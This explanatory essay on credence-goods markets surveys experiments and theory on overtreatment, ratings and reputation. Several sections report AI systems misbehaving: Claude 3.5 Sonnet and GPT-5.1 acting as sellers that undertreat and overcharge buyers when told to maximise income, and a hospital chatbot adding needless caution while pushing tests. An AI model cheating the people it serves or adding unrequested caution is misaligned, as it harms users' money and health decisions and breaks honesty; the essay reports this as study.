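Overtreatment was rare among the students but is common in real markets. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a study in which 50 of 180 Swiss dentists recommended treatment to a patient who needed none. In another study, more than half the repairs mechanics made during undercover visits were unnecessary. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that on 348 taxi rides researchers took in Athens, drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city, and overcharged 23% of foreign passengers but only 6% of Greek ones. Ordinary customers would have seen healthy teeth, a working car and the right destination. The researchers could detect the cheating because they knew beforehand what treatment or repair was needed or, for the taxis, because they sent three passengers along the same route at almost the same time and recorded each ride by GPS.

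Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter give several reasons why medicine differs from their experiment. Doctors usually can't set their own prices, and the official prices may make the more expensive treatment more profitable. Insurers often pay, so patients worry less about unnecessary treatment. Doctors are also often unsure what is wrong, so a liability rule that lets patients sue for too little treatment can encourage overtreatment. In the laboratory, where diagnosis was perfect, liability reduced cheating.

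Both rules are also hard to enforce. A court can't easily establish whether a patient still has a headache. A repaired car may break down a few weeks later for an unrelated reason, or because its owner neglected it. Kerschbamer and Sutter add that a mechanic can get round a verifiability rule by showing the customer old parts from somebody else's car.

### Human buyers and AI sellers

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) had people play a single round of the game online, with four sellers competing for four buyers. The human sellers were fairly honest, with about 30% planning to cheat at least one buyer. Without a rule, 66% of buyers went to a seller.

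Erlei then replaced the human sellers with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and told it to earn as much as possible for the person it represented. Without a rule, the model always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. Only 44% to 50% of buyers went to the AI seller, depending on what data it had received. In the version with no extra data, four buyers together earned 3.6, compared with 7.4 in the human market. They would have earned 6.4 if they had all stayed away. The sellers' combined income rose from 3.2 to 5.2. Under the liability rule, buyers were about as willing to go to an AI seller as to a human one.

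The result under the verifiability rule was more worrying. When Erlei gave the model records of 300 human buyers' choices, it set prices of 4 and 8, which have equal markups. In theory, equal markups show buyers that they can trust a seller, because the seller earns the same profit from either treatment. Buyers went to the model as often as to human sellers, but it still gave every buyer the cheap treatment.

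In a further experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model, and most did. Each seller played six games and in three of them could also choose the model's objective. They could tell it to maximise their own income, maximise the joint income of buyer and seller, or be fair to both, or they could give it no objective. Erlei told some buyers, but not others, which objective each seller had chosen.

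| When sellers chose the objective and there was no rule | Objective hidden | Objective disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who went to a seller | 66% | 80% |
| Efficiency | 52% | 74% |
| Share choosing an AI that maximises the seller's income | 53% | 11% |
| Share choosing an AI that maximises joint income | 20% | 58% |

Disclosure helped because it gave buyers information they could not get from their results. An AI that maximises the joint income of buyer and seller has no reason to undertreat or overtreat, since both reduce that income. It may still overcharge, because that only moves money from buyer to seller. When buyers and sellers were all AI models and the liability rule applied, sellers with this objective overcharged in 92% of cases.

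The benefit also depends on the disclosure being true, which Erlei guaranteed in the experiment. Without regulation, a selfish seller could claim to have a generous AI. Sellers also have a reason to hide the truth, since with no rule they earned most when every AI maximised its seller's income and buyers didn't know.

### AI agents on both sides

Erlei and Meub let OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 play both buyers and sellers. In single-round markets, every buyer entered under the liability rule. With no rule, hardly any buyers entered unless the sellers were told to maximise joint income.

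The researchers then ran markets of 16 rounds without a liability rule. Each agent could see its own past prices, choices and earnings. Prices fell quickly, and with no rule and selfish sellers, almost all buyers were trading from the fourth round on. Buyers seemed to pay attention to the low prices and ignore the incentives that the markups gave sellers.

| Instruction to sellers | Undertreatment rate with no rule |
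|---|---|
| Maximise your own income | 100% |
| No instruction | 87% to 100% |
| Care only about fairness | 2% to 5% |
| Maximise joint income | 3% to 6% |

These rates describe what sellers intended to do with all four buyers, including those who went elsewhere. Each range covers markets with and without recognisable sellers.

Undertreatment is the one kind of cheating that buyers can see, but seeing it doesn't discipline sellers if buyers don't act on it. Selfish sellers continued to cheat, and the AI buyers kept returning at prices like 4, where a buyer who always gets the cheap treatment earns only 1 on average. Four buyers together earned $55 over the 16 rounds when they could recognise the selfish sellers, and $160 when they couldn't. They would have earned $102 by staying away. When the sellers had no instruction, the effect was the opposite, and buyers earned $184 with recognisable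 sellers and $103 without.

The verifiability rule didn't reliably help these agents either. Sellers who cared about fairness rarely undertreated, but they often overtreated, which fits the idea that a seller can even out incomes by providing unnecessary treatment. Sellers who maximised joint income treated buyers well but charged too little to cover their costs. With no rule, four of them together lost about $60 over the 16 rounds, so a real business could not continue this way.

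Both studies gave short written instructions to particular models, so other models or wordings could produce different rates. But in both, the AI sellers' objective affected their honesty more than the verifiability rule did.

### Overtreatment in AI advice

An AI assistant's advice can fail in similar ways, even though the assistant doesn't sell treatments. Erlei and Meub don't extend the model to this case, so the comparison is an inference. If the assistant tells the driver to replace a gasket when the radiator is cracked, the leak returns and she can see that the advice was bad. Advice to do more than she needs to may leave no such evidence.

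| Counterpart of overtreatment | Example | What the user sees | Who might benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless purchase | A new radiator when a gasket would do | The car works | A company that earns commission |
| Needless caution | A visit to the doctor about a harmless rash | The rash clears up | A developer that fears lawsuits |
| Needless further use | Ten exchanges about a question that one could settle | She gets her answer | A company that earns more from longer use |

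The user may notice how much money or time she spent, but she can't tell from the result that it was too much. Based on the model, she could look at how the company earns its money. A flat monthly fee is like the mechanic's single price, because the company gains nothing extra when the driver buys a radiator. But a flat fee doesn't remove the company's reason to be cautious.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on caution in *Directional AI Advice*. They gave randomly chosen patients at a Chinese hospital access to a medical chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot added a warning 88% of the time when it mentioned antibiotics and 70% of the time when it mentioned other ordinary medicines. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any warning 94.5% of the time.

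The researchers' explanation is that a developer could face legal trouble if a patient reacts badly to a medicine it recommended, whereas patients and the health system pay for unnecessary tests. In the model's terms, a test has the higher markup for the developer.

Access to the chatbot raised the share of visits that included a test by 2.7 percentage points, from about 23%, and lowered the share that ended in a prescription by 4.6 points, from about 87%. This doesn't prove that the chatbot caused overtreatment. Some of the extra tests may have been useful, and because Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, some of the warnings may have spared patients unnecessary medicines. Chen and colleagues leave open whether patients were better off. A patient whose test finds nothing wrong can't tell from the result whether she needed it, because a necessary test can also find nothing.

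Making developers liable for bad results might reduce the AI equivalent of undertreatment, but it could also increase needless caution, as it can among doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis. Detecting overtreatment requires knowing what the user needed. An auditor could copy the dental study by giving an AI assistant cases where the right advice is to do nothing or choose a cheap remedy. Repeating this test would be much easier with an AI assistant than with 180 dentists.

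Comparing assistants can help when nobody knows the right answer. Chen and colleagues sent the patients' opening messages to six other AI models. All six recommended tests without a warning at least 92% of the time, but they recommended medicines without one anywhere from 10% to 56% of the time. Wording explains part of this range, since one model often wrote that a doctor "may prescribe" a medicine, which the researchers counted as a recommendation. They argue that medical evidence alone can't explain such large differences, so how cautious a model is must depend partly on its developer's choices. The comparison doesn't show which model gives the best advice about medicines or whether all of them recommend too many tests.

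## Ratings that pool many people's outcomes

Buyers in the experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had only their own experience to learn from. With a rating system, a buyer can also learn from many other buyers' cases, including cases from before she met the seller. A seller who cheats one customer may then lose others.

For ordinary goods, the extra cases can be very informative. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions the chance of correctly predicting a seller's type was above 95%. But an eBay buyer can usually see whether the right item arrived in good condition, while someone who rates a garage or a doctor often has much less evidence about the quality of the work.

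### From an outcome to a score

Suppose the driver gives five stars to the garage that fitted her radiator, because the leak has stopped and the staff were friendly. If a gasket would have been enough, other drivers can't learn from her rating, or from a thousand like it, that the garage did more work than the car needed.

Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton (2014), in *Credence Services*, analysed 158 Yelp reviews, some of doctors and mechanics and others of hair stylists, masseuses and house cleaners. The reviews of doctors and mechanics contained more claims without supporting evidence. A patient can support "this doctor was prompt" by saying when the doctor arrived, but she rarely has evidence that the doctor's medical knowledge is up to date. Readers in a separate experiment found claims about qualities like medical knowledge less credible than claims about qualities like promptness. A doctor's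 star rating may therefore be good evidence of punctuality but poor evidence of skill. New York's report cards on heart surgeons avoided this problem by counting deaths, although surgeons could still choose their patients.

The score also depends on who leaves a rating. In *Market Performance and Review System Informativeness*, Louis, Markopoulos and colleagues mention app developers who ask users whether they enjoy the app, then invite those who say yes to rate it publicly and those who say no to send private feedback. Suppose 70% of an app's users are satisfied, and 30% of the satisfied users leave a rating but only 10% of the others do. Of every 100 users, 21 leave a good rating and 3 a bad one, so 87.5% of the ratings are good. Having more users would make this figure more precise but would not bring it closer to 70%.

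Averaging loses information when people want different things. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an online experiment in which average ratings raised earnings when all consumers ranked the products in the same order. When tastes differed, ratings left average earnings unchanged and shifted money towards whichever type of consumer the early ratings happened to favour. Showing consumers ratings filtered by type helped.

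A rating may also reflect the price. *Harvesting Ratings* models a market where consumers rate value for money, and later buyers can't tell whether a good rating came from high quality or a discount. A low-quality newcomer can therefore charge little at first to collect good ratings.

### A market that ratings improved

In *The Value of Rating Systems in Credence Goods Markets*, Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues (2025) tested five-star ratings in a credence-goods market like the one described earlier. They compared four versions of the market, varying whether there were public ratings and whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds.

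Angerer (2023) describes the procedure in the registration of a replication. Students play for 16 rounds in groups of eight. A buyer chooses one of four sellers, sees her payoff and can then rate the seller from one to five stars. From the fifth round on, everyone sees each seller's average rating. The treatments cost the seller as much as in the standard game, and he can charge 8, the price of the expensive treatment, whichever treatment he provides. Again, a buyer can tell from her payoff whether she was undertreated, but not whether she was overcharged.

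Angerer and colleagues found that ratings significantly improved the market. Buyers who saw only public ratings did about as well as buyers who had only their own experience with each seller. Having both did not improve results further, mainly because either one alone made the market highly efficient.

Ratings may work less well when sellers compete on price. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, found significantly more fraud when experts set their own prices than when prices were fixed, even though experts could build a reputation in both cases. Competition lowered prices, which discouraged experts from competing on quality. This might help explain why reputation had so little effect in the experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, where sellers set their own prices.

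### A market that ratings did not improve

In these experiments, a bad result is always the seller's fault. In *Uncertainty and Reputation Effects in Credence Goods Markets* (2021), Schniter, Tracy and Zíka added bad luck as a possible cause. They recruited 297 people as advisors and 324 as buyers for a three-round online game.

Half the buyers needed an expensive service, and the rest were better off with a cheap do-it-yourself option. Advisors earned more when buyers chose the expensive service, so they had a reason to recommend it to everyone. In one version the advisor's test was right three-quarters of the time, and in another each service worked two-thirds of the time. In some groups, buyers rated their advisor as "satisfied", "neutral" or "unsatisfied" after seeing what they had earned, and the advisor's next buyer saw that rating.

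The table shows how many advisors planned to recommend the expensive service to buyers who didn't need it, and what buyers earned per round. In the version without bad luck, buyers would have earned 23 on average if every advisor had been honest and every buyer had followed the advice.

| Version | Dishonest advisors, no ratings | Dishonest advisors, with ratings | Buyer's income, no ratings | Buyer's income, with ratings |
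|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bad luck | 19.6% | 6.0% | 21.7 | 21.1 |
| Test right 3/4 of the time | 12.0% | 7.8% | 19.3 | 20.4 |
| Service works 2/3 of the time | 14.0% | 8.0% | 21.2 | 20.1 |

Across all versions of the experiment combined, ratings reduced dishonesty by a statistically significant amount, but they didn't significantly change buyers' incomes in any version. Schniter and colleagues say in one version of their abstract that uncertainty reduced dishonesty, and in another that it had no effect. The data fit the second statement better, because the differences between the certain and uncertain versions of the experiment were not statistically significant.

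Without bad luck, a buyer could tell from her payoff that she had bought a service she didn't need, and this made an "unsatisfied" rating 71 percentage points more likely. When the test could be wrong, the most common rating after a needless purchase was "satisfied", seemingly because buyers gave the advisor the benefit of the doubt.

They were usually right to do so. With a faulty test, an honest advisor recommends the expensive service to a quarter of the buyers who don't need it, while a dishonest one recommends it to all of them. Since only 7.8% of advisors were dishonest, about three in four needless recommendations were honest mistakes. But a dishonest advisor is four times as likely as an honest one to make a needless recommendation, so three in a row from the same advisor would multiply the odds of dishonesty by 64. A buyer who clicks "satisfied" after a needless recommendation hides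 this evidence from the next buyer.

Buyers made the opposite mistake when a service failed by chance. A failure made an "unsatisfied" rating 27 percentage points more likely. But the service was equally likely to fail whether the advisor was honest or not (a likelihood ratio of 1), so a failure should have left the advisor's reputation unchanged. This is an instance of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Buyers didn't blame the advisor in the same way when the do-it-yourself option failed.

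Later buyers relied on these ratings. They were about 60 percentage points more likely to consult an advisor rated "satisfied" than one rated "unsatisfied". They showed no sign of relying on the ratings less when luck had made them less informative.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Several features of the experiments differ, so it isn't possible to say which one explains the results.

| | Angerer and colleagues | Schniter and colleagues |
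|---|---|---|
| Main kinds of cheating | Undertreatment and overcharging | Overtreatment |
| Can bad luck cause a bad result? | No | Yes, in two of three versions |
| Rounds | 16 | 3 |
| Score that buyers see | Average of all ratings | Latest rating |
| When sellers or advisors choose their conduct | Every round | Once, before the first round |

Luck is a plausible explanation, but it can't be the only one, because ratings also failed to raise incomes in Schniter and colleagues' version without luck. Incomes had little room to rise in that version, since four in five advisors were honest even without ratings and buyers already earned 21.7 out of a possible 23. The advisors also couldn't behave better after a bad rating, because they had fixed their advice in advance.

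Averaging many buyers' ratings would have reduced the effect of luck. If a service fails a third of the time, the latest buyer's experience is a poor guide to the advisor, but over 30 buyers the share of failures will typically be within about 9 percentage points of a third. Averaging wouldn't correct the tendency to forgive overtreatment, because most buyers share it. A better rating form might ask buyers what happened instead of how satisfied they are. If buyers had reported whether they turned out to need the service, the ratings would have shown an honest advisor selling it to about a quarter of those who didn't need it and a dishonest one selling it to nearly all of them.

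Even accurate reports can encourage overtreatment when diagnosis is unreliable. *Credence goods, consumer feedback and (in)efficiency* (Ayouni and Lanzi, 2022) models a market in which each customer tells later ones which treatment she received and whether it worked. Later customers use these reports to judge how good the expert's diagnosis is. When his diagnosis fails, the expert gives the expensive treatment even though a big problem is unlikely, presumably because a cheap treatment that failed would reveal that he hadn't known what was wrong. He wouldn't do this without public feedback.

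Ratings can also lose their effect when combined with another protection. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports an experiment in which agents advised clients on the value of jars of coins and had an interest in making one jar seem more valuable. Client ratings curbed self-serving advice, but only when agents did not have to disclose this conflict of interest.

### What computer shops charged for the same repair

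Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) tested ratings in a field study of German computer shops, reported in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*. They bought 12 identical refurbished laptops and loosened the memory modules, so the laptops beeped and wouldn't start. A technician only had to push the modules back in. Of 30 shops surveyed later, 28 called the fault easy or very easy to diagnose.

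In the first part of the study, the researchers varied what customers told the shop. A website that interprets the beeps suggests a memory fault or, less likely, a main board fault. Some customers repeated one of these guesses to the shop, and others gave a price limit that roughly matched one.

| What the customer said | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause or price | €38 |
| It may be the memory (correct) | €45 |
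| Go ahead if it costs less than €50 | €47 |
| It may be the main board (wrong) | €85 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €200 | €87 |

Without a single bill of €450, the fourth average would be €67. The wrong guess and the high limit led to much higher prices, while the correct guess and the low limit didn't save money. Shops claimed unnecessary services or repairs in 22% of cases after a wrong guess or high limit and in 7% of other cases. Since customers can't tell whether their guesses are right, Kerschbamer and colleagues advise them to keep their guesses to themselves. The same advice might apply to the driver if her AI assistant suspects the radiator, although the study didn't involve AI.

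Nearly every shop fixed the laptop, so a customer who looked only at the result would have found almost no difference between them. In the second part of the study, the researchers tested whether customers could learn more from online ratings. They sent customers to 58 shops in Berlin, all of which repaired the laptop. Shops with above-median ratings charged €43 on average, and the others charged €60. The difference was just significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

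This is surprising, because customers don't know what a repair should cost. Two assistants read about 3,000 reviews of these shops and recorded what each one mentioned. Unfriendly staff and failed repairs best predicted a low rating, and price had less influence. The researchers conclude that shops that visibly treat customers well also tend to cheat them less in ways they can't detect. This may not hold elsewhere, since a dishonest shop can learn to be friendly.

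Some reviews were misleading. Yelp's software labels the reviews it rates most reliable as "recommended", and only 23% of the Berlin shops' reviews qualified. Of the others, 76% gave five stars, compared with 54% of the recommended reviews. The researchers estimated that a shop with three positive recommended reviews charged about €24 less than an otherwise similar shop with none, while three positive reviews that weren't recommended were associated with a price about €21 higher. Positive Google reviews were also associated with lower prices, but negative ones had no significant relation to price.

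The study could detect overcharging because it compared many shops' bills for the same fault. A rating site could make a similar comparison if customers reported their cars' symptoms and what they paid. The driver could then learn that one garage fits new radiators three times as often as its competitors, though she would still need to know whether the garages get similar cars.

### Inflated and fake ratings

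Ratings can become less informative even when nobody fakes them. Schniter and colleagues cite *Reputation Inflation* (2019), in which Filippas, Horton and Golden show that customers' ratings have become more positive over time. Quality improved somewhat, but the paper attributes the rise mainly to customers feeling worse about giving bad ratings.

Suppose good sellers receive five stars from 95% of their customers and bad sellers from 85%. A five-star rating is only 1.1 times as likely for a good seller as for a bad one, so it barely helps a reader tell them apart. A lower rating is three times as likely for a bad seller as for a good one. Most of the information is therefore in the few complaints, and a reader who looks at the average may miss it.

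Fake praise has a similar effect. Louis and colleagues cite consumer groups' estimates that 30% to 40% of online reviews are fake, using a broad definition that includes undisclosed deals with reviewers. They add that AI has made convincing fakes cheaper to write.

To measure the damage, they ran a laboratory market in which 144 participants traded for 90 rounds in groups of three buyers and three sellers. In each round, sellers chose a price and either high or low quality. Buyers saw the prices and a "good" or "bad" review of each seller's quality in the previous round. A computer produced the reviews, so the researchers could control how often the reviews were wrong. For the first 45 rounds, reviews were reliable in some markets and unreliable in others. In a third set of markets, nearly all high-quality sellers got good reviews, but so did most low-quality ones. A fourth set had the reverse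 problem, with too many bad reviews.

Unreliable reviews reduced trade, quality and total gains. Markets with too many good reviews did better than those with too many bad ones, as one would expect if buyers could still learn from the rare complaints. In the last 45 rounds, the researchers made reviews reliable in every market. This could restore trust in some markets, but the results suggest it didn't after a period of excessive praise. Removing fake reviews may therefore not be enough to win back users who have learned to ignore positive reviews.

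### Votes for chatbots

Most chatbot ratings differ from all of these because people give them before they have any outcome to report. A user who clicks thumbs-up below an answer has usually just read it. The driver could approve of the advice to replace her radiator before taking the car to a garage.

Public preference leaderboards have the same limitation. On a typical leaderboard, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two AI models whose names are hidden, and votes for the better one. The operator converts the votes into scores. A common formula for the chance that one model beats another is:

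*chance of winning* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Here *d* is the first model's lead in points. A lead of 100 points means it should win about 64% of the votes, excluding ties.

This method avoids some weaknesses of shop reviews. Both models answer the same question, so neither can score better by getting easier questions, and hidden names make it harder for a developer's supporters to favour its model. But the voter can judge only what she sees on the screen, such as whether an answer is clear, polite and confident.

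Suppose 70% of the repairs that model A recommends succeed, compared with 90% for model B. Voters can't tell which model gives better advice, and 60% of them prefer A's style, so A will lead by about 70 rating points. Another million votes would only make the operator more certain of that lead. The Berlin study gives some reason to hope that pleasant advisors also give better advice, but a developer can improve a model's manner without improving its advice, especially by training it on users' ratings.

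A developer allowed to test several versions and publish only the best score can also benefit from luck. If ten versions are all exactly as good as a rival and each is compared with it in 1,000 votes, the luckiest will win about 52.4% of its votes on average, which looks like a lead of 17 rating points.

Votes are more informative when the user can check the answer before voting, as a programmer can by running the code. Leaderboards that report votes on these questions separately are closer to ratings based on outcomes. Separate rankings for beginners and specialists would also help if the two groups want different things, as the consumers in Bohren and colleagues' experiment did.

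When advice takes longer to prove right or wrong, the company could ask again later. The driver's assistant could check after a month whether the leak had stopped, which part the garage had replaced and how much it had charged. If the company had randomly assigned drivers to two versions of the assistant, it could compare the two groups' repairs and bills. If one version stopped as many leaks as the other at half the cost, it would be the better advisor.

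## How concern for reputation changes what an advisor does

An advisor who expects clients to look at his record has a reason to protect it. This usually encourages him to be honest, since bad advice can lose him future business. But he may protect his record only until he would gain more by betraying a client than by keeping it intact, or he may give worse advice because it makes him look better.

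### Future business as a deterrent

Suppose an advisor earns 1 unit in every period that a client trusts him. Economists express how much he values the future as a discount factor, which is what one unit earned next period is worth to him now. It is below 1 if he is impatient or if the relationship might end for other reasons. With a discount factor of 0.9, the client's future business is worth:

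0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

If cheating would certainly lose the advisor his client, it pays only if it earns him more than 9 units on top of his normal income for that period. The deterrent is weaker if the client might not notice. The table shows the extra gain above which cheating pays.

| Chance that the client finds out | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
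|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Concern for reputation does little to deter overtreatment, because the client's result doesn't reveal it. However much the advisor values her future business, he won't lose it over something she never discovers.

The deterrent also fails if both of them know when the relationship will end. Suppose the tenth period is the last. The advisor has nothing to lose then, so he will cheat. The client expects this and won't trust him in the tenth period, however well he has behaved. The advisor therefore gains nothing in the tenth period by behaving well in the ninth, so he will cheat in the ninth too. The same reasoning, which economists call backward induction, applies to the eighth period and every earlier one, so the client never trusts him.

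Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied a game by Reinhard Selten in which a chain store could fight its first rivals to scare off later ones. Backward induction implies that the store never will, and they point out that this conflicts with the common observation that people try to build reputations early on. They added a small amount of uncertainty about what the players want, which is enough to make a reputation worth building.

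The same change restores trust in the example. Suppose the client thinks the advisor might be honest by nature, and will trust him in the last period if she puts the chance of that at 50% or more. With two periods left, a 25% chance is enough, because a selfish advisor has a reason to behave well for one more period. Each additional period halves the required chance again, as long as the advisor cares enough about the future, so with ten periods left a chance of 1 in 1,024 is enough. A selfish advisor will then behave well at first and become more likely to cheat as the end approaches.

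### Credibility built in order to spend it

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled people deciding whether to trust an advisor whose motives they don't know. The advisor can show that he is reliable only through his actions, so he becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. This can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract, but the advisor sometimes benefits more from exploiting the trust he has built.

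With a discount factor of 0.9 and certain discovery, a selfish advisor behaves honestly whenever cheating would gain him less than 9 units. If all the client's cases so far have been below that limit, she can't tell from her good outcomes which kind of advisor she has. Each outcome has a likelihood ratio of 1, so if she started with even odds, they are still even after 1,000 good outcomes.

The client's record is more useful if a selfish advisor sometimes shows a fault. The table assumes that a faithful advisor never shows a fault and that the client starts out 50% confident that her advisor is faithful.

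| Clean cases | Confidence if an unfaithful advisor never slips | Confidence if he shows a fault in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 73% |
| 300 | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 50% | Over 99.99% |

The right-hand column is reassuring only about advisors who slip up. An advisor who is waiting for a large opportunity to profit from dishonesty will be careful not to slip up before then. A driver whose garage has been honest about wiper blades and oil changes has therefore learned little about whether it will be honest when her engine fails. She would learn more from other customers whose engines failed, or she could get a second opinion on any repair worth more to the garage than her future business.

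In Sobel's theory as applied here, the advisor can betray the client for gain only once, because the client will recognise the betrayal. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the theory to advisors who are sometimes honestly wrong. They studied people with inside information whose announcements can move asset prices. Because the information is imperfect, the public can't tell a lie from a mistake, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

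Honest errors make occasional deception harder to detect. Suppose an honest stock tipster is right 80% of the time. Another has equally good information but reverses one tip in ten to profit from misleading people. He is wrong 26% of the time instead of 20% (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%). At the error rates used earlier, a client would need about 290 tips to tell them apart. If honest tips were always right, the client could identify the dishonest tipster from his first false tip.

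### Why reputations fade

Even an advisor who wants to keep a good reputation may eventually lose it. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study a long-lived player who deals with a succession of short-lived ones. In their main example, read here as a story about advice, the advisor chooses between careful and careless work, and each client decides whether to trust him:

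| | Client trusts | Client doesn't trust |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | Advisor 2, client 3 | Advisor 0, client 2 |
| Careless work | Advisor 3, client 0 | Advisor 1, client 1 |

A client should trust the advisor if careful work is more likely than not. But the advisor always earns 1 more by being careless, so only concern for his reputation can make him careful. Clients see only a public signal, such as a good or bad result, and not how he works. The signal is good more often if he was careful. Clients also think he might be careful by nature.

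At first this uncertainty helps him. If he is patient enough, he can earn nearly as much as if he could promise to be careful forever, which may be more than he could earn if clients knew he was self-interested. Cripps and colleagues prove that the benefit can't last, because if he is self-interested, clients will almost certainly learn it eventually.

A strong reputation barely changes after one bad result. Suppose a careful advisor gets good results 90% of the time and a careless one 60% of the time. A bad result is then four times as likely from the careless advisor. A client who was 60% confident that her advisor was careful drops to 27% after one bad result, but a client who was 99.9% confident drops only to 99.6%. The second client's advisor can therefore lapse more than once with little damage to his reputation each time, but repeated lapses gradually reveal that he isn't reliably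 careful. For the same reason, lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a firm's reputation as "entrenched" after a long run of good results.

If clients could see an advisor's conduct directly, his reputation could last, because a single lapse would give him away. According to Cripps and colleagues, Benabou and Laroque's opportunists also reveal themselves eventually. They may still never be fully found out, because the public can get ever closer to certainty without reaching it.

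A long record is better evidence that an advisor has been careful than that they will stay careful. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations last only if something keeps renewing clients' uncertainty. For instance, customers who know that a garage may have changed hands will take a bad repair seriously even after twenty good years, so the owner has to keep doing careful work.

### The mechanic who avoids a needed repair

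In the cases so far, concern for reputation has made selfish advisors behave better for a while. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a market in which the same concern makes a good advisor behave worse and nobody gains anything. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) explains and extends the model.

A mechanic serves one motorist after another. Each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The motorist's payoff is 1 from the right repair, −2 from the wrong one, and 0 from staying away. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as his customer, so he would always choose the right repair if he had only one customer. But there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad and replaces every engine. Each motorist knows which repairs earlier customers received, but not which they needed.

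A good mechanic replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. After seven in a row, the probability is 56%. After eight it is 72%, and motorists stay away even if they expect a good mechanic to be honest, because they accept at most a two in three chance that he is bad. The market then unravels:

1. Suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, all of them necessary, and the eighth car also needs a new engine.
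2. If he replaces it, he earns 1 and loses all his future customers. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses 2 but proves that he isn't the bad mechanic. With a discount factor of 0.9, his future is then worth up to 9, for a total of 7.
3. He therefore prefers the tune-up, although it is the wrong repair.
4. The eighth motorist foresees this. A bad mechanic will replace her engine whatever it needs, and a good one will do a tune-up whatever it needs, so she stays away.
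5. Seven replacements are now enough to ruin him, so he faces the same temptation after six. The argument continues back to the first motorist.

The more patient the mechanic is, the closer his average income is to zero. If he cared less about the future, he would repair the cars correctly.

The market can unravel even when motorists can find out whether earlier repairs worked. Ely and colleagues consider a version in which a car runs afterwards only if it received the repair it needed, and everyone can see whether it runs. Outcomes are far more informative here than in the driver's case, where a needless radiator leaves the car working perfectly. The market still unravels for a sufficiently patient mechanic if his diagnosis is sometimes wrong, however rarely, because a run of honest engine replacements can then look like the work of a bad mechanic.

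The effect depends on customers being able to stay away, which prevents the mechanic from proving himself, and on the chance that anything he could do to deserve their trust might be mistaken for bad conduct. Ely and colleagues suggest that a stockbroker could face the same problem. If some brokers always say that times are good, an honest broker may announce bad times to avoid looking like one of them.

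Ely and Välimäki also describe several ways to avoid these losses. The market can survive if customers already think it likely enough that the mechanic is committed to honesty. He could also pay each customer enough to make the visit worthwhile whatever he does to her car, since a bad mechanic wouldn't do this. Finally, they show that the losses are avoidable if customers have long-run aims too. A motorist who expects to return for years might accept some risk now to find out what the mechanic is like, which a one-time visitor would not.

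Such a collapse has not been common in experiments. Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, varied whether later players could see a long-run player's past choices, in a game where reputation could help or harm. Reputation seldom did harm, and when it conflicted with concern for the other player, the long-run player usually put the other player first. Reputation also helped less than theory predicts, much as recognising sellers had little effect in the credence-goods experiments.

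This is good evidence against the complete unravelling, which requires everyone to reason through a long chain of other people's expectations, but weaker evidence against the mechanic's temptation. A real mechanic who has just recommended three expensive repairs to people who know each other may hesitate to recommend a fourth, even if his customers have never thought about it.

### Telling clients what they already believe

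Motorists in the model fear a particular kind of fraud, but clients may also worry that an advisor is incompetent, which gives him a reason to agree with them. *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, applies this idea to news outlets. A reader who is unsure how accurate a source is will reasonably think better of it if its reports match her existing beliefs, because accurate sources usually report what is likely. An outlet that wants to look accurate may therefore slant its reports towards its readers' beliefs.

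In one version of an experiment at the Toulouse School of Economics, a computer draws a ball from a jar of seven green balls and three blue ones, and an advisor says which colour it drew. The advisor is equally likely to be perfect, meaning always right, or defective, meaning right half the time. A perfect advisor says green 70% of the time and a defective one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that he is perfect rises from 50% to 58% if he says green and falls to 38% if he says blue.

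Now suppose the advisor is a person who doesn't know whether he is perfect, and who wants the client to think he is. His information points to blue. There is a 56% chance that the ball really is blue, so a client who wants to guess correctly should hear "blue". The advisor's best choice depends on whether she will later see the ball:

| What he says | Average confidence in him if she never sees the ball | Average confidence in him if she does |
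|---|---|---|
| Blue (honest) | 38% | 38% |
| Green (slanted) | 58% | 29% |

Agreeing with her expectations gains him 21 percentage points if she never sees the ball, but loses him 8 if she always does, because she is then more likely to catch him in an error. Honesty is his best policy only if she sees the ball more than about 71% of the time. Visible outcomes can therefore improve advice even before anyone uses them to choose an advisor. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise predict less slant where readers get independent evidence of the truth, and where competing outlets might expose each other's errors.

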